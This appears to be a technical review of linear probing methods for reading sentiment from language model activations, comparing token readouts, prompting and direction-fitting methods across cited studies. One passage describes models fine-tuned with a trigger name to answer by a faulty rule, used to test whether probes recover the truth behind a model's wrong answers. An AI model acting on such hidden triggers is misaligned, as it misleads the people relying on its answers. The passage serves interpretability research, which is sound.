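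With four strongly emotional words, the average signal is 4 × 2.0 / 100 = 0.08 and the noise is 0.1, so mean pooling is mediocre. A method that could find those four words would be almost perfect. Taking the maximum score is a crude way to do this, but the largest of the 96 noise values is typically about 2.5, which exceeds the 2.0 signal from an emotional word. Mean pooling works best when many tokens carry a weak signal, as they might if attention spreads a reviewer's attitude over the rest of the text. If the model instead collects the sentiment in one summary token, averaging dilutes the signal.

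Mean pooling can be more or less accurate on longer reviews. If a review has four strong emotional words regardless of its length, accuracy is 96% at 20 tokens, 79% at 100 and 66% at 400. If the number of emotional words grows in proportion to length, accuracy increases with length.

Assuming independent noise overstates the benefit of averaging, because tokens in the same review share a topic and a style, and attention heads copy information to them from the same earlier words. If the noise at any two tokens has a correlation of just 0.1, averaging 100 tokens reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.33 of its single-token value instead of 0.1, and the 93% in the second row drops to 68%. A trained probe can recover part of this loss by choosing a direction along which the shared noise is weak.

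### Final token and pooling in three Llama models

In their three Llama models, all instruction-tuned, Di Palma and colleagues compared the final token with five alternatives: mean, max, min, the three joined together, and the untrained attention method. These are the test accuracies of the best final-token probe and the best pooled probe over all layers and classifiers:

| Dataset (test texts) | 1B: final / pooled | 3B: final / pooled | 8B: final / pooled |
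|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (7,000) | 90.09 / 94.00 | 91.77 / 95.23 | 92.73 / 95.79 |
| SST-2 (1,821) | 93.52 / 94.50 | 95.22 / 95.94 | 95.33 / 96.05 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (1,066) | 87.89 / 89.39 | 89.49 / 90.90 | 91.83 / 92.03 |
| Emotion (2,000) | 68.30 / 78.80 | 69.40 / 82.20 | 68.85 / 86.85 |

Pooling comes out ahead in all twelve comparisons, but the leads differ enormously in how much they mean. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ texts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the 8B model, treating the two accuracies as independent gives:

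| Dataset | Lead of pooling (points) | Standard error of the lead | Lead in texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 3.06 | 0.39 | 214 |
| SST-2 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 13 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.20 | 1.18 | 2 |
| Emotion | 18.00 | 1.28 | 360 |

The leads on IMDb and Emotion are far too large to be sampling noise. The lead on Rotten Tomatoes is only two sentences. The SST-2 lead is harder to judge because both probes classified the same sentences, so its standard error depends on how often they disagreed. The 13-sentence lead is 1.8 standard errors if they disagreed on 50 sentences and 1.1 if they disagreed on 150.

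Pooling also had more chances to score well by luck, because the table compares the best of five pooling methods with only one way of reading the final token. With twelve classifiers and 32 layers, that is up to 1,920 pooling probes against 384 final-token probes. The study lists no validation set, and ranking probes by test accuracy favours the larger group.

If all candidates were equally good and their test scores differed only by independent sampling noise, the best of 1,920 would beat the best of 384 by about half a standard error, which is 0.1 points on IMDb, 0.2 on SST-2 and 0.4 on Rotten Tomatoes. Real candidates are neither equally good nor independent, so these estimates are rough, but they are large enough to erase the lead on Rotten Tomatoes and too small to matter on IMDb.

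For the 8B model on IMDb, the most accurate readout joined the mean, maximum and minimum together. The mean alone reached 95.76% accuracy, with only two fewer reviews classified correctly out of 7,000, so averaging is enough to explain the gain on these reviews.

The result on Emotion probably has a different cause. The dataset's texts are short Twitter messages, so the last token is never far from the emotional word, but pooling still scores 10 to 18 points higher. In the 8B model, the best pooled probe reads the states after one layer, before attention has copied much to the final token. Pooling these states gives the probe something close to a list of the words in the message. That may be most of the information it needs if particular words tend to go with particular hashtags.

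Max pooling does well here with LightGBM, a classifier that combines many decision trees, even though it looks weak in theory. It reaches 86.55% with the 8B model, compared with 86.85% for a linear classifier on the joined vector. Di Palma and colleagues also found that max pooling works well with other tree-based classifiers. Their explanation is that decision trees split data at thresholds, and a single strongly activating token can push the maximum above a threshold. The best readout therefore depends on the classifier as well as the texts.

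### Taking a maximum with a direction fitted elsewhere

Sadeghi and Becker also compared the last token with max pooling on Yelp reviews cut to 120 words. The last token separated positive from negative reviews better in all three of their models, and it also separated true from false answers better.

This comparison favors the last token, because the directions were fitted to last-token states. They separate the two classes there, but they weren't trained to stay low at the other hundred or more tokens in a review. They can take high values at those tokens for reasons unrelated to sentiment, and a maximum over the tokens selects those values. The result is therefore a good reason not to fit a direction at the last token and then take its maximum over other tokens, but it is much weaker evidence about a probe trained on max-pooled states from the start.

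### A benchmark with longer reviews

*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling methods on 17 concepts in three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B), which have had no instruction tuning. For sentiment, it used 700 positive and 700 negative IMDb reviews in windows of 300 to 500 tokens, much longer than the texts in the other two studies. The other concepts include academic tone and hedging, the use of phrases such as "it may be that".

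Agarwal measured AUROC with five-fold cross-validation: the probe trains on four fifths of the passages and scores the remaining fifth, until it has scored every passage once. All 19 methods used the same layer within a model, the last of Llama's 32 layers and layer 28 of Gemma's 42. The results for sentiment and the averages over all 17 concepts are quite different:

| Readout | Sentiment, Llama | Sentiment, Gemma | 17 concepts, Llama | 17 concepts, Gemma |
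|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.934 | 0.905 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Mean of last 4 tokens | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| Mean of last 8 tokens | 0.894 | 0.911 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| Mean of last 16 tokens | 0.893 | 0.922 | 0.769 | 0.775 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.878 | 0.922 | 0.767 | 0.775 |
| "Hierarchical" mean | 0.898 | 0.946 | 0.780 | 0.784 |
| Max of each entry | 0.839 | 0.887 | 0.751 | 0.753 |
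| Mean weighted by the model's attention | 0.856 | 0.863 | 0.775 | 0.765 |
| Mean of content words | 0.874 | 0.920 | 0.766 | 0.773 |

In Llama, the sentiment score falls steadily as the window grows from the last token to the whole review, while in Gemma it rises slightly. With 700 reviews per class, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 0.01, assuming the scores are independent. Llama's advantage of 0.056 for the last token over the mean is therefore well beyond sampling noise, but Gemma's advantage of 0.017 for the mean could be chance.

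Max pooling is worse than the mean in both models, and restricting the mean to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs doesn't improve it. This may be because attention has already spread sentiment from emotional words to other tokens by these late layers, as the work on commas and full stops suggests.

The benchmark's headline result, however, favors the hierarchical mean, which Agarwal recommends as the best general method. Its average AUROC over all concepts and models is 0.7799, against 0.7700 for the plain mean and 0.7640 for the last token. Several features of the published results make this ranking hard to trust.

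### Formulas that don't match the scores

The hierarchical mean divides the text into four chunks of nearly equal size, averages each chunk, and then averages the four results. If the number of tokens is a multiple of four, this is exactly the plain mean. If it isn't, the difference is tiny. A text of 301 tokens has chunks of 76, 76, 76 and 73 tokens, and the last chunk gets 25% of the weight where the plain mean would give it 24.3%. Moving less than 1% of the weight can't plausibly lift the AUROC for sentiment from 0.922 to 0.946 in Gemma and from 0.878 to 0.898 in Llama. (For very short texts the two methods can differ more, and the benchmark has short texts for two other concepts, but not for sentiment.)

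The code therefore probably computed something other than the published formula. If it joined the four chunk means end to end, for example, the result would not be an average. The probe would have had four times as many inputs, which would have preserved roughly where in the review each opinion appeared. That method might still be useful.

Other rows of the benchmark have similar problems:

- Two methods share the formula $v = h_1$, the state of the first token, but their average scores are 0.5018 and 0.6633. Agarwal explains the score at chance level by the marker that opens every text, which contains no information about the passage. That is a sound explanation, because a state at the first position can't depend on anything later. But then the other method should also be at chance, and in Llama it scores 1.000 on one of the concepts.
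- A single token chosen at random scores 0.877 for sentiment in Llama and 0.921 in Gemma, within 0.001 of the mean of all tokens in both models. On average, a random token comes after only half of the review, and it is often a word like "the".
- In Gemma, the method that weights tokens by the model's attention and a method that selects attention heads by their accuracy have the same average to four decimals, and their scores also coincide on one concept after another.
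- Agarwal reports that a method based on grammatical relations found no relations in any passage, because of a parser fault, and fell back to the plain mean every time.

The paper's description of the classifier may also be wrong. It defines the score as that of a logistic probe, but the averages of all 19 methods, 0.738 for Llama and 0.741 for Gemma, match the averages it reports elsewhere for mean-difference directions, not those for logistic regression. The sentiment scores therefore probably come from mean-difference directions.

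### Concepts that score below chance

Five of the 17 concepts have AUROCs of about 0.4, which is too far below 0.5 to be chance. With 700 passages per class, a probe at chance has a standard error of about 0.015. The last-token probe for hedging in Llama scores 0.391, seven standard errors below 0.5. Probes that are reliably wrong have learned something, although Agarwal describes the five scores as near chance and concludes that the models hardly represent these concepts at the chosen layer.

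For these concepts, Agarwal made each negative passage by copying a positive one and removing or replacing the relevant words. If cross-validation puts the original in the training set and the copy in the test set, the probe will tend to get the copy wrong, because it was trained on an almost identical passage with the opposite label. The paper doesn't mention keeping such pairs together, so this is a likely but unconfirmed cause of the probe's errors.

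This badly distorts the ranking, because when every method scores below 0.5, the method that learns least ranks first. On hedging in Llama, the first token scores 0.507, the best of all 19 methods, although it carries no information. Across the whole benchmark, its average rank is slightly better than the last token's, 13.00 against 13.12.

The result for Llama also depends on these concepts. The hierarchical mean leads the last token by 0.003 on average. Without hedging and legal formality, two of the concepts on which both methods score below chance, the last token leads instead, with 0.832 against 0.825. In Gemma, leaving out four such concepts reduces the hierarchical mean's lead from 0.019 to 0.009.

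Agarwal argues that the practical benefit of the hierarchical mean is in concepts of medium difficulty, including sentiment, and claims that it beats the last token by 0.042 to 0.113 for every one of these concepts in every model. The paper's detailed results contradict this. The hierarchical mean is 0.037 worse for sentiment in Llama, 0.22 worse for conditional statements in Gemma, and only 0.007 better for frustration in Llama.

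The significance test doesn't support the ranking either. It covers only concepts that passed a linearity check, and sentiment failed this check in Llama and Gemma, where a small non-linear probe did clearly better than the linear one. The plain mean and the last token also differ by only 6.15 in average rank, less than the 8.07 the test requires, so the plain mean isn't significantly better even by the benchmark's own test.

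The sentiment data avoid the problem of near-identical pairs because the positive and negative reviews are independent texts. The last token and the plain mean also have the two simplest formulas, so coding errors are less likely to affect their comparison. Readers can reasonably treat those two rows as weak evidence and ignore the overall ranking.

### Why the results disagree

The sharpest disagreement concerns one model and one source of reviews. With the 8B Llama model and IMDb, Di Palma and colleagues got better results from pooling, and Agarwal got better results from the last token. The two experiments differ in several respects at once:

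| | Di Palma and colleagues | Agarwal |
|---|---|---|
| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | Base |
| Length of reviews | At most 132 (no unit given) | 300 to 500 tokens |
| Layer | The best one for each readout | The last one for both |
| Classifier | The best of up to twelve | Probably the mean-difference direction |
| Measure | Accuracy | AUROC |

Text length alone doesn't explain the results, though it fits the polarity datasets within the Llama study. In the 8B model, pooling leads by 0.2 and 0.7 points on single sentences and by 3.1 on the longer IMDb reviews, as expected if the last token retains less information about earlier opinions as a text gets longer. But the last token should then do even worse on reviews of 300 to 500 tokens, and in Llama it did best there. Length can also hurt the mean, since four strong words contribute less to the average as the text grows. These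 studies don't show which effect is larger for a given kind of review.

The classifier is a more promising explanation. A mean-difference direction doesn't correct for variation between reviews that is unrelated to sentiment, such as differences in genre or plot, and an average over 400 tokens contains a lot of this variation. A trained classifier can learn to discount it, so mean pooling would look worse in the benchmark than in the Llama study. But this doesn't explain why Gemma shows no such loss.

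Layer choice may also contribute. In a model's last layer, each token's state has to help predict the next word, so a mean over all tokens may mostly carry information about upcoming words. However, Agarwal chose the layer in each model where mean pooling did best on average across all concepts. That should have favoured the mean, yet Llama's result for sentiment went against it.

Much of the variation in how well max pooling works comes from how the probe was fitted. Max pooling does poorly with a direction fitted at the last token and with what is probably a mean-difference direction, but it does well with decision trees trained on the pooled states. A comparison of readouts is only fair if each readout has its own trained probe.

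### Choosing a readout in practice

Testing both readouts on one's own data is cheap. The language model has to process the whole text either way, and a running average needs no more storage than a single state:

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \frac{h_t - m_{t-1}}{t}$$

In one pass over the labelled texts, a researcher can save both the final token's state and the mean over tokens at several layers. They can then train the same classifier on each, choose the layer and readout on a validation set, and measure that choice once on a test set. For single sentences, the final token is a sensible starting point because averaging helps so little. For whole reviews, the mean at a layer near the middle is the better first guess because it led by three to four points in all three Llama models.

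Detecting a small difference in accuracy between two probes requires a larger test set than researchers usually have. Suppose the probes disagree on 5% of sentences and one has a true accuracy 0.7 percentage points higher. Detecting that difference with 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 7,600 to 8,000 sentences, more than four times the size of the SST-2 test set.

Neither of the broad comparisons tests an obvious candidate, the final state joined to the mean. In the simple noise model, if the final token and the mean are each right 93% of the time and their errors are independent, combining them would raise accuracy to 98%. Their errors surely overlap in practice, so the real gain would be smaller. But in principle the two readouts fail on different reviews, since a neutral closing sentence mainly hurts the final token and a long plot summary mainly hurts the mean.

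## Does asking the model about the text change where to read?

When a question about sentiment follows a review, the last token of the prompt is usually a better place to read sentiment than the last token of the review, especially when labelled texts are scarce. But a probe at that token may only be detecting the answer the model is about to give.

### Why a question helps

If a review ends in "I watched it on a Tuesday.", the reviewer's verdict does little to help the model predict, at the full stop, how the next sentence starts. If the prompt continues with "Is this review positive? Answer yes or no.", the next word depends almost entirely on the verdict. Attention heads that copy sentiment from earlier tokens now improve the prediction, so a well-trained model is likely to use them. Reading the activations at the last token of such a prompt is called prompted probing.

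A question placed after the review doesn't change the hidden states of the review's tokens, so it only has an effect at its own tokens. Putting the question first can change those states too, but takes more compute when there are several questions. With ten 40-token questions about a 300-token review, putting the question first means processing 10 × 340 = 3,400 tokens. With the question last, the model can process the review once and reuse the result, which takes 300 + 10 × 40 = 700 tokens.

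### Three prompts in ChatGPT-4o

Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested this on a snapshot of OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, with four tasks:

| Task | Texts | Test set (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Passages labelled by experts | 149 / 373 |
| Violence | The same passages | 222 / 300 |
| Correct or incorrect answer | The model's own answers to SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions | 1,013 / 1,017 |
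| Sentiment | Rotten Tomatoes excerpts | 871 / 835 |

They compared three conditions:

- No prompt: the model sees only the text.
- Suffix only: a request after the text asks whether it contains, say, violence, and tells the model to answer "Yes" or "No".
- Prefix and suffix: the request comes before the text, and a short question follows it.

In each condition, they trained a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state, taken about 75% of the way through the model's layers, where probes did best both with and without a question.

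The prompted probe outperformed the unprompted one, and the gap was widest when there were few training examples. Tillman and Mossing report this as a general result and don't name sentiment as an exception, but they plot their AUROCs only as curves and give no figure for the gain on sentiment. The suffix alone helped almost as much as the prefix and suffix together, so most of the benefit comes from what happens after the model has read the text.

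A simple model shows why the gap should shrink with more data. Suppose hidden states have $d$ entries with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the average positive and negative states are a distance $\delta$ apart. A mean-difference direction estimated from $n$ texts per class then has an accuracy of roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{2}\cdot\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + 2d/n}}\right)$$

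The second fraction measures how closely the estimated direction matches the true one. Suppose $d$ is 1,000 and a question increases $\delta$ from 3 to 4. Accuracy then rises from 74% to 86% with 50 texts per class, but only from 93% to 98% with 5,000.

Tillman and Mossing also tested whether moderation probes trained on English passages worked in other languages, and whether those trained on single messages worked on conversations. Among probes that were equally accurate on data like their training data, prompted probes did as well as or better than unprompted ones on the new data. They did not run these tests for sentiment.

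They also tried averaging over all the tokens in the passage, after scaling every hidden state to the same length. This did substantially worse than reading the last token, though they don't break the result down by task or prompt. When a question follows the passage, this is expected, because the average leaves out the hidden states at the question's tokens. Without a question, the result is somewhat at odds with Di Palma and colleagues' finding that pooling did slightly better on Rotten Tomatoes. Sadeghi and Becker, who asked no question, found the last token significantly better than mean or max pooling in 8 of 12 comparisons and never significantly worse, but they fitted their directions at the last token.

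Sentiment was also the task on which last-token probes did best, while SAE features pooled over tokens did worse when labels were scarce. Tillman and Mossing suspect that most of the sentiment signal is at the last token and that other tokens mainly add noise. That may be true of these excerpts, which are only about 20 words long, but the result is weak evidence about full reviews.

### Does it matter which question one asks?

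*Meta-Task Prompting Elicits Embeddings from Large Language Models* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) varied the question put to Llama-2 7B, an older open model. The prompts describe a task, quote the sentence and end in "means in one word:". The researchers trained a logistic regression on the last token's final-layer state and measured accuracy on several datasets, including Rotten Tomatoes (which they call MR) and SST-2.

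| Task for which they wrote the prompt | Rotten Tomatoes | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 91.82 | 96.54 |
| Sentiment of product reviews | 91.17 | 96.60 |
| Subjective or objective sentence | 91.88 | 95.66 |
| Polarity of short phrases | 91.10 | 95.72 |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 90.33 | 94.67 |
| Type of question | 88.97 | 94.18 |
| No task described | 90.63 | 95.00 |

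Describing the sentiment task raised accuracy by 1.2 and 1.5 points over the general prompt. On SST-2 that is about 28 sentences out of 1,821. The worst prompt, about types of question, cost 2.9 and 2.4 points compared with the film-review prompt. Close relatives of the sentiment question worked about as well as the question itself, so the exact wording doesn't seem critical. (Every condition had some prompt, so these results show the effect of the wording, not of adding a prompt in the first place.)

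Asking about sentiment can, however, make the vectors less useful for other tasks. On benchmarks of general similarity in meaning between sentences, Lei and colleagues got an average score of 67.06 with sentiment prompts and 70.03 with the general one. The last token's state apparently held more information about sentiment and less about everything else in the sentence. That is fine for a sentiment probe but bad for anyone who wants to reuse the same vectors for other purposes.

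### Reading from tokens the model generates

One can also let the model write a reply and read the reply's hidden states. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, compared the last generated token with the mean over all 128 generated tokens, mostly in Qwen3-14B. They tested image captions, mathematics problems, science questions and proteins, but not sentiment.

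They didn't train probes either. They asked the model to imagine the scene in each caption, then measured whether captions with similar hidden states belonged to images that a vision model also represents as similar. On this measure of alignment, the mean over generated tokens scored 0.41 and the best single token 0.29. The mean over the prompt's tokens scored 0.18, no better than reading one token near the end of the prompt.

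The last generated token did badly in a retrieval test by Wang and colleagues. They took each caption's ten nearest neighbours according to the language model and counted how many were also among the ten nearest images. The share was 12.1% for the mean over generated tokens, 6.2% for the last token of the caption and 2.9% for the last generated token. A likely reason is that generation stopped after 128 tokens, often mid-sentence, so the last token had no special role.

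For sentiment, the analogous method would be to ask the model to describe the reviewer's attitude and average the activations over its reply. This might work well, but it requires generating text for every review. And if the reply contains "the reviewer was disappointed", the probe can succeed by detecting the judgment the model has written.

### Is the probe reading sentiment or the coming answer?

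Prompted probing has the same problem in a less obvious form. Apart from a rescaling step, the model's preference for answering "positive" over "negative" is

$$(u_{\text{pos}} - u_{\text{neg}}) \cdot h$$

where $h$ is the last token's state after the final layer and each $u$ holds the model's output weights for one word. The model's answer is thus itself the output of a linear probe. Logistic regression on the same state can find these weights, or better ones, and its success may show only that the model can answer the question.

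Whether to ask the model about the text depends on what one wants to measure. Asking is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether the model can tell praise from complaint, since an unprompted probe on the last token may understate that ability if the sentiment is stored at other tokens. But if the claim is that the model encodes sentiment whenever it reads a review, an unprompted probe is the right test, because the question itself might cause the model to compute what the probe finds.

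In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule when it contained "Bob". A model's answer could therefore differ from the correct one. In the sentiment task, the faulty rule was to call a review positive if it contained any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. The name came first, then the review, then a question about its sentiment.

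They trained probes at the last prompt token on easy Alice examples and tested them on hard Bob examples. If a probe detects the model's upcoming answer, its output should follow Bob's rule. A probe trained directly on Bob's answers reached an AUROC of 0.69 against the true labels, and one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts reached 0.99. Logistic regression transferred from Alice to Bob recovered 82% of this gap, an AUROC of about 0.94, so it mostly tracked the review's true sentiment even when the model was about to answer by Bob's rule.

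This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the worry, because Bob's rule doesn't require the true sentiment and the name indicated from the start which rule applied.

But the result depends on the layer. Mallen and colleagues read the earliest layer at which a probe came within 5% of its best above-chance performance. Across their datasets, probes in later layers sometimes matched the model's wrong answers instead of the correct ones. Tillman and Mossing read at 75% of the model's depth, which may be late enough to have this problem. They also found that combining a prompted probe with the model's own yes-or-no score did not substantially improve on the better of the two, as one would expect if both contain much the same information.

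Lei and colleagues' results are further evidence that the last token holds more than the answer the model is about to give. With the prompt about question types, the model had no reason to answer "positive" or "negative", but the probe still classified 94.18% of SST-2 sentences correctly. The sentiment prompt raised accuracy by 2.4 points.

Anyone using a prompted probe can easily check what it reads by training it on prompts that ask "Is this review positive?" and testing it on prompts that ask "Is this review negative?" Its AUROC should stay about the same if it reads sentiment, but fall far below 0.5 if it reads the model's upcoming "yes".

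### Why not just take the model's answer?

Di Palma and colleagues compared their unprompted probes with the answers given by the same Llama models. "Zero-shot" means the prompt contained no solved examples. The last row for each model shows the best probe over all layers and readouts.

| Model | Method | SST-2 | IMDb | Rotten Tomatoes | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Zero-shot answer | 72.10 | 68.98 | 69.23 | 21.40 |
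| | "Step-by-step" answer | 49.92 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 34.75 |
| | Best probe | 94.50 | 94.00 | 89.40 | 78.80 |
| 3B | Zero-shot answer | 77.59 | 83.97 | 72.79 | 37.50 |
| | "Step-by-step" answer | 91.54 | 93.06 | 87.43 | 46.45 |
| | Best probe | 95.94 | 95.23 | 90.90 | 82.20 |
| 8B | Zero-shot answer | 93.41 | 94.61 | 90.24 | 44.55 |
| | "Step-by-step" answer | 91.65 | 93.63 | 87.71 | 56.05 |
| | Best probe | 96.05 | 95.79 | 92.03 | 86.85 |

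The probe's lead over the zero-shot answer on SST-2 shrinks from 22 points in the 1B model to less than 3 in the 8B model, almost entirely because the answers improve. Part of the lead in the smaller models reflects poor prompts. The prompts required a bare 0 or 1 and put the instructions in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written them. The "step-by-step" prompt told the model to reason privately and output only the digit. Although this prevented the model from reasoning in writing, the change of wording raised the 3B model's accuracy on SST-2 by 14 points. The 1B model's scores of 50% are what it would get by giving the same reply to every review.

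The comparison also favours the probes because they learned from thousands of labelled texts. This matters most for Emotion, where the labels come from hashtags. A probe can learn how the writers used those hashtags, while a model given no examples has to predict the labels without that information.

On IMDb, however, the 8B model's zero-shot answers were 94.61% accurate, compared with 92.73% for the best unprompted probe on the last token. The difference is more than four standard errors, even though the probe was trained on 7,000 labelled reviews. On the single sentences of SST-2, the same kind of probe beat the zero-shot answers by 1.9 points. These results are consistent with the idea that a question helps most when the verdict may be far from the end of the text, though the two datasets also differ in other ways.

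Tillman and Mossing avoided the problem of reply formats by scoring the difference between the model's "Yes" and "No" logits. Scored this way, ChatGPT-4o's zero-shot answers were a strong baseline, which probes beat only with enough training data. Adding 1 to 32 solved examples to the prompt didn't improve the answers, and on the moderation tasks more examples tended to make them worse. They tested this only on the answers, not on the prompted probe. Without labelled texts, the logit difference is therefore the obvious choice. With some labels, one can train a probe on the same prompt with little extra computation, since the model has already produced the hidden states.

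## Which direction in the hidden state separates positive from negative best?

With enough labelled texts, the direction that best separates positive from negative is usually one that accounts for how much hidden states vary among texts with the same label. The difference between the average positive and average negative states ignores this variation, and in one model it separates the two classes little better than chance. It can be the better choice when labelled texts are scarce or when the aim is to change the model's output.

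### From the mean difference to the Fisher discriminant

Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average hidden states of positive and negative texts. The mean-difference direction is $\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$. The Fisher discriminant adjusts it by the within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$, a matrix that records how much each entry varies among texts with the same label and how the entries vary together:

$$w_{\text{Fisher}} = \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

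If hidden states follow a normal distribution with the same covariance in both classes, the score of a random positive text minus that of a random negative one has mean $w \cdot \Delta\mu$ and variance $2\,w^\top \Sigma_W w$. The AUROC of a direction $w$ is therefore

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \Delta\mu}{\sqrt{2\, w^\top \Sigma_W w}}\right)$$

and under these assumptions no direction has a higher AUROC than Fisher's.

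Suppose hidden states have two uncorrelated entries, with $\Delta\mu = (1, 1)$ and within-class variances of 1 and 9. The mean-difference direction adds the entries, giving a sum whose class means are 2 apart and whose within-class variance is 10. Its AUROC is $\Phi(2/\sqrt{20})$, or about 0.67. Fisher's direction, (1, 1/9), has an AUROC of about 0.77. The first entry alone gives 0.76, so including the noisier second entry raises AUROC slightly at a ninth of the first entry's weight but lowers it considerably at equal weight.

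Sadeghi and Becker join the two directions in one family:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. A very large $\lambda$ swamps the covariance and leaves the mean difference, while $\lambda = 0$ gives the Fisher direction. They measure $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per entry, which is 5 in the example:

| $\lambda$ | Direction | AUROC |
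|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher) | (1, 0.11) | 0.77 |
| $0.1\tau$ | (1, 0.16) | 0.77 |
| $\tau$ | (1, 0.43) | 0.73 |
| $10\tau$ | (1, 0.86) | 0.68 |
| Infinite (mean difference) | (1, 1) | 0.67 |

### Why a small sample can reverse the order

The example assumes that the variances are known. For Llama 3.1 8B, $\Sigma_W$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and Sadeghi and Becker estimated it from 1,000 reviews. These reviews deviate from their class averages in at most 998 independent directions, so the estimated variance is zero in at least 3,098 others, and the matrix has no inverse. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, $w_\lambda$ approaches the part of $\Delta\mu$ that lies in those zero-variance directions. Along it, all positive training reviews get one score and all negative ones another, which looks like perfect separation. But the variance is zero only because the sample is small, and new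 reviews will vary in those directions.

The problem persists when there are slightly more texts than entries. Suppose there are 1,000 uncorrelated entries, half with variance 1 and half with variance 9, and the class averages differ by the same amount in each. If the Fisher direction would reach an AUROC of 0.98 with unlimited data, standard large-sample approximations give:

| Labelled texts | Fisher | Mean difference |
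|---|---|---|
| 200 | No inverse | 0.65 |
| 1,100 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Unlimited | 0.98 | 0.90 |

With 1,100 texts, the estimated covariance matrix makes some directions look far less noisy than they are, and inverting it gives those directions huge weights. The mean difference requires estimating only 1,000 numbers and avoids this error.

A moderate $\lambda$ limits the damage. On held-out Yelp reviews, Sadeghi and Becker's best sentiment direction used $\lambda = 3\tau$ in Llama (AUROC 0.981) and Qwen (0.966), and $\lambda = \tau$ in Gemma (0.978). The mean difference did much worse, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.89 across the three models and two concepts (sentiment and truthfulness).

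The mean difference does worst on Gemma, where it reads sentiment with an AUROC of only 0.631. Most of the vector's length lies along directions that carry no sentiment, the same problem as the noisy second entry in the example but much worse. Sampling error may contribute, because when hidden states vary enormously, the averages of two groups of 500 reviews can differ substantially by chance.

### Logistic regression, principal components and interventions

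Logistic regression needs no covariance matrix, but it finds the same direction as Fisher's method if data is unlimited and the classes are normally distributed with a shared covariance. With fewer texts than hidden-state entries, it can usually separate the training texts perfectly. When it can, its direction approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty on large weights shrinks. The maximum-margin direction keeps the closest training texts as far from the boundary as possible.

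A very strong penalty pulls it towards the mean difference instead. When all weights are zero, every text has a predicted probability of one half, so the first step of training moves $w$ in proportion to

$$\sum_i \left(y_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) h_i$$

When the numbers of positive and negative texts are equal, this sum is parallel to $\Delta\mu$. Logistic regression therefore also gives a range of directions, depending on its penalty, which has much the same effect as $\lambda$.

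Principal component analysis (PCA) ignores the labels and takes the direction in which the hidden states vary most. In the two-entry example, that direction lies almost exactly along the noisy second entry, and its AUROC is about 0.60. PCA works only if sentiment is the main source of variation, as it might be in template sentences that differ in one emotional word.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Tigges and colleagues used for their ablations, learns a direction $\theta$ of length 1 by swapping the component along $\theta$ between texts of opposite sentiment:

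$$h' = h + (\theta \cdot h_{\text{other}} - \theta \cdot h)\,\theta$$

After each swap, DAS adjusts $\theta$ so that the model is more likely to predict the word that fits the other text, such as "great" instead of "terrible". Every step requires running the model and computing gradients through it, so DAS takes far more compute than subtracting two averages.

### How similar are the directions?

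Tigges and colleagues applied five methods to the same adjectives in toy film reviews, using hidden states from the first layer of GPT-2 small. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones:

| | DAS | K-means | Logistic regression | Mean difference | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| K-means | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
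| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Mean difference | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| PCA | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

A random direction had a cosine of at most 0.02 with any of the five. Tigges and colleagues conclude that all five are noisy estimates of one underlying direction. The five do agree, but the methods all used the same few dozen adjectives in one template, so any quirk of those words would affect all of them. Logistic regression and the mean difference gave nearly identical directions, as one would expect from a strongly penalised classifier on a small sample. The lowest cosine among the five, 0.73, still corresponds to an angle of 43 degrees.

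The choice of method matters on other text. Tigges and colleagues took tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, whose sentiment activations were in the top or bottom 0.1%, and had GPT-4 judge whether each token was positive or negative in its context. The sign of the activation matched GPT-4's label for 89% of tokens with logistic regression, 86% with DAS, 81% with PCA, 80% with the mean difference and 78% with K-means. Logistic regression and the mean difference are nine points apart here, even though their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99. These figures cover only the most extreme activations, and a person checked GPT-4's labels only cursorily.

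### Which method did best in the broad benchmark?

Agarwal compared four methods across the benchmark's 17 concepts, 19 readouts and three base models. The average AUROCs were 0.737 for the mean difference, 0.731 for logistic regression, 0.706 for PCA and 0.591 for representation engineering (RepE), a method based on differences between paired texts.

The lead of 0.006 over logistic regression is weak evidence against Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the mean difference did far worse than the covariance-adjusted directions. The averages include the five concepts that score below chance, probably because of near-copied passages. On those concepts, a method that fits the training texts more closely gets a lower score. This flaw would produce the pattern Agarwal reports, in which logistic regression matches or beats the mean difference on the easy concepts and falls behind on the hard ones.

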